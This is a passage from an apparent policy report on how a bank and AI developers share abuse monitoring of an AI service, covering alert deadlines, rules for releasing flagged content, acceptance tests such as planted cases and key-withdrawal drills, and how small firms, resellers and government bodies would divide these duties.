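A quick first look could reduce the work. Suppose an analyst spends five minutes on each of the 40 cases and closes 32, then gives the other eight the full 45 minutes. The total falls from 30 hours to a little over nine. But a patient thief's case may seem harmless in the first five minutes, so a second analyst should reread some of the 32 closed cases.

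The bank can tell early which rate it faces. If the true average is four cases a day, the chance of receiving 12 or more on a given day is below one in a thousand. A bank that receives 40 on its first ordinary day should call the developer that afternoon and ask for a different threshold, or at least ask how many honest customers have the same problem.

### Deadlines for an alert

Neither company has published deadlines for customers to deal with these alerts, so the ones below are suggestions. For comparison, under its *Escalation procedures* for technical support, the security company Sophos brings in a manager after two or eight hours for the most urgent cases, and after 48 or 72 hours for the next level.

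| Severity | Example | Bank opens the case | Bank acts or explains | If the bank misses the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | Somebody uses the bank's key to attack a retailer | 1 hour | 4 hours | Anthropic suspends the key |
| High | An employee sends hundreds of variations of a refused request | 8 hours | 2 business days | Anthropic calls a named officer |
| Low | The fraud team pastes in scam emails | 3 business days | 10 business days | The case goes into a monthly report to internal audit |

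One hour is a strict limit, but a thief running an automated attack at two requests a second can send 7,200 requests in that time. The bank may want to let its software withdraw a key automatically when a critical alert arrives, as long as each key belongs to one application. Otherwise a false alarm about the fraud team could also stop the loan assistant.

Meeting the one-hour deadline costs more than the reading does. Somebody has to be available all 168 hours of the week, which takes more than four full-time people if each works 40. A large bank can give this job to its security desk, which is already staffed at night. Anyone else would struggle to meet the deadline without an outside security firm.

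Anthropic should accept deadlines too. After suspending any part of the bank's service, it could have a person answer the phone within an hour, provide the category and request identifiers within four hours, and decide the appeal within 24. If Anthropic can't justify the suspension by then, it would restore access and keep monitoring. At the bank's volume, an outage as long as Belo's would interrupt about 12,500 sessions, so the contract should also let unaffected workspaces keep running.

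Even so, the bank needs another model ready, as commenters on the Belo case advised, according to Tom's Hardware. This is good advice if the bank has already tested the second model on its loan files. An untested model could end the outage but produce bad summaries.

### What content the bank may release

An appeal can require the bank to show somebody the text it has worked hard to keep private. It should decide in advance who can approve this, because a suspended company will be tempted to send everything. These levels are also suggestions:

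- The alert's category, severity, time and request identifiers go to Anthropic without approval.
- The analyst on duty may send a description in the bank's own words, without client details.
- The head of security and a bank lawyer together may release the flagged requests after removing client data.
- The general counsel must approve the release of a whole session that contains client files, after checking for privileged material and suspicious activity reports.
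- The legal department handles requests from police and courts. If somebody's life is in danger, the duty officer may release what the police need and tell the lawyers afterwards.

OpenAI (2025) follows much the same rule when governments ask for its users' data. It requires valid legal process, or a good-faith belief that someone faces death or serious physical injury.

Many releases will be easy to approve. Requests from a thief using the bank's key usually contain no client data, so the bank loses little by sharing them. Cases involving employees are harder because their suspicious requests may include the files they were working on. In those cases, the bank might let the auditor read the session and report only whether it looks like honest work.

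After suspending or terminating a customer, OpenAI may share information about abusive content as reasonably necessary to protect its services or anyone else. This could help warn the retailer, but the bank may not want OpenAI to share text that the bank sent to prove its innocence. The approval to release text should therefore state the purpose and a deletion date, and forbid further sharing except with a victim or where the law requires it.

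### Acceptance tests

The bank should run the tests before it moves client files onto the service, and again each year. It first needs the developer's written permission, naming the test dates and accounts, because OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to bypass protective measures and an unannounced test might lead to a real suspension. It should also switch on its activity log, which keeps events for six years but doesn't record anything from before the customer turned it on, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*. The timings for key withdrawal and staff access come from Anthropic's documentation. The test designs and pass marks below are suggestions.

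Planted cases test detection and response. The simplest is an agreed harmless phrase that always raises an alert, like the standard test file for antivirus software. It shows that alerts reach the right people, but not that the scanner can recognise an attack. To test recognition, the bank's testers can spread a mock attack over several sessions and aim it at one of the bank's own decoy servers. They should use an ordinary workspace. Workspaces enrolled in the programme described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* have looser cyber safeguards for approved security staff, so results from them wouldn't apply to a loan officer's account.

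The number of planted cases decides how much the bank learns:

- If the scanner catches 18 out of 20, its true detection rate for such cases is probably between 70% and 97%.
- If it catches 14 out of 14, the bank can be 95% confident that the rate is above 80%.
- Raising that to 90% takes 29 cases without a miss.

The bank should record when the testers sent the first request, when the alert arrived, when an analyst opened it and when somebody acted. The analysts mustn't know which cases are tests, but the head of internal audit can keep a list of them so that somebody can tell a drill from a real attack before the bank warns a retailer.

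To test key withdrawal, the bank stores invented files in a spare workspace, disables the key and keeps submitting requests to read the files. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt the data within about an hour. The June 2026 version adds that requests already under way may still succeed during that hour. The test passes if, after the hour, all the files are unreadable and the bank's cloud log contains no further use of the key.

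The workspace has to be a spare one because a customer can't remove or replace a key after attaching it, and the June version warned that disabling the key made the data permanently inaccessible. The bank should also find out what the key never covered. In June, that included the Console's workbench and data that Anthropic kept for less than 24 hours. The same test applies to OpenAI's version, because OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ* states that the company never sees or stores the customer's master key.

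In the disputed-suspension drill, Anthropic suspends a test workspace over a mistaken suspicion that both sides agreed on in advance. The staff who handle the appeal don't know it's a test. The bank passes if the right officer gets the message and releases only what the rules allow. Anthropic passes if a person answers, gives reasons specific enough to investigate, and restores access within 24 hours. A bank on Bedrock should also check that the email address on its AWS account still reaches a current employee, because AWS sends questions about possible abuse there and may suspend a customer that doesn't answer.

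In the stolen credential drill, a tester copies the loan assistant's key and uses it at night from a machine outside the bank's network. The tester sends requests about the decoy server while the loan assistant keeps using the key. This checks whether the scanner can pick out a thief's requests among ordinary ones. Afterwards the bank revokes the key, and the tester tries again from a second machine.

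Short-lived keys would limit the damage from a miss. Anthropic requires members of its Cyber Verification Program to replace API keys at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment would then work for another three and a half days on average, whereas the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. From 15 December 2026, the programme's basic tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. The bank could adopt the same rule for its loan assistant, but a thief who can still read the place where the bank stores new keys will regain access within a week.

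The last test is whether the developer announces changes to the model. Under OpenAI's agreement, the company notifies customers of an update that materially reduces what the service can do. A customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract, on thirty days' notice. Five days is enough to run 1,100 loan files if the bank has them ready. "Materially" is vague, but the contract could define it as a fall of five percentage points on the bank's own files, or any new restriction on a listed kind of work. During a three-month trial, the bank compares every change its checks detect with the notices it received. One unexplained alarm may come from a hardware change, but several would justify asking for the developer's release records.

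Anthropic's *Zero data retention* warns that a programmer who signs in to Claude Code with a personal account, or with another organisation's key, is not covered by their employer's arrangement. The bank can also easily check whether its settings prevent this by asking a few employees to try signing in these ways.

### Signs that the monitoring has stopped working

An arrangement that passes its tests in January may have stopped working by June. The bank and its auditor should look for these signs, all of which are inferences from how the systems work:

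- Alerts stop arriving. At an average of four a day, the chance of two empty days in a row is about 0.03%, so the bank should investigate on the third morning and not wait months.
- Analysts close cases in under a minute, or without opening the stored text.
- The number of open cases grows every week.
- The cloud log contains no use of the bank's key by the scanner for a whole day. Anthropic keeps keys in memory for short periods, so single reads may be missing, but the scanner can't analyse new text indefinitely without the key.
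- Somebody has shortened the storage period from 30 days to seven.
- Anthropic's staff viewed text for a safety review, and the bank can find no flag or alert from that time.
- The scanner catches planted cases during the announced test week and misses them in other weeks.

The list leaves out long runs of false alarms because most alerts will be false even when the scanner works well. But analysts may get used to false alarms and stop reading the alerts. Planting one test case a month would keep them alert and give the bank a detection rate that covers the whole year.

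### A small firm, a reseller and a government body

The entries in the bank's table are suggestions for a deployer with trained reviewers and enough bargaining power to change the developer's terms. Other deployers would assign the rights differently.

| Right | Small firm | Reseller | Government body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Store the content | Developer or cloud provider | Each end customer if it can, otherwise the reseller | Agency, in its own country |
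| Hold the keys | Developer or cloud provider | Whoever stores the content | Agency |
| Run detection | Developer or cloud provider | Developer, with the reseller's own filters | Developer's software, with cleared staff |
| Receive alerts | Developer or cloud provider, then the owner and an outside contact | Reseller and the affected customer | Agency's security staff and its inspector general |
| Read content | Developer's or cloud provider's reviewers | The affected customer's staff | Cleared staff |
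| Suspend service | Developer or cloud provider, after a phone call unless an attack is under way | Reseller for one customer; developer for the reseller | Agency; developer after a warning |
| Hear appeals | A reviewer who didn't order the suspension | Reseller first, then developer | Cleared independent auditor |
| Tell third parties | Developer or cloud provider | Reseller tells its customers; developer tells other victims | Agency, with a report to its inspector general |
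| Audit the monitoring | A shared audit that the developer publishes | One auditor for both reseller and developer | Cleared independent auditor |

A mortgage broker with ten employees and 100 sessions a day would get an alert about every 50 days, assuming one case per 5,000 sessions. Only a planted case can show whether the scanner works, because a month without alerts would be normal. Nobody at the firm could meet a one-hour deadline at night. The firm may also be unable to keep the logs itself, because Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that filling in the application form doesn't guarantee access. It is probably better off letting the developer's reviewers read flagged text, which also avoids sending alerts about the owner to the owner. The broker can still name an outside contact, such as its IT company, and keep a second model available.

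A reseller might be a software company that sells a loan assistant to 50 credit unions. OpenAI lets customers build applications for others but forbids them to resell access to an account or pass on API keys, and holds them responsible for everything their users do. If requests from all 50 credit unions arrive under one identity, a thief at one of them could get the whole product suspended. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* therefore recommends that companies store an identifier with each call and give each user a hashed identifier, which lets Anthropic locate a violation without learning the user's name. It also suggests warning, slowing down or suspending users who repeatedly break the rules.

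The reseller has a commercial reason to go easy on the credit union, its largest customer, so it shouldn't be the only one to receive alerts about the credit union's use. Sending a copy to the credit union's security staff addresses misuse by a rogue employee. If the credit union itself is responsible for the misuse, the developer needs at least the alert's category, severity and hashed identifier.

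Anthropic's rules for security products are a useful template for overseeing resellers. Each service needs its own approval, a security contact and a named company officer who signs off. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the reseller's staff run the model and customers get only finished work that the staff have reviewed. It also accepts defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet take applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. The rules get stricter as the reseller loses control over what people ask, and a developer could reasonably apply the same scale to other dangerous uses.

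A government body may be unable to show the developer anything because its content is secret or its own rules forbid outside reviewers. In the United States, an agency may also buy through a reseller. For one such route, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* form a contract between Anthropic and the agency, but the order goes through the reseller Carahsoft. The contract should name the office that receives alerts. Otherwise, alerts may go to a sales team without clearance to read them.

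The worst arrangement for a government would be for the same agency to store the text, receive the alerts and decide whether its own use was lawful. An inspector general, who investigates an agency from inside but doesn't report to the managers under investigation, is a natural second recipient of the alerts. Suspension is harder to arrange, because the defence department fears that a supplier might switch off a model during an operation. One compromise would let a named senior official order the service to continue for 72 hours, with the order going to the inspector general at the same time. The official could abuse this power for three days, but the inspector general would have the signed order as a record.

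Governments outside the United States also have to ask where the text goes. CX Today's questions for any zero-retention contract include which jurisdictions can reach the provider's infrastructure. If an AWS customer lets Bedrock spread its requests across regions, retained text is stored in whichever region processed the request. In June, Anthropic offered customer-managed keys only in US regions. A European ministry could therefore hold its own key and still have its prompts stored in Ohio, where an American court can order the provider to preserve them.
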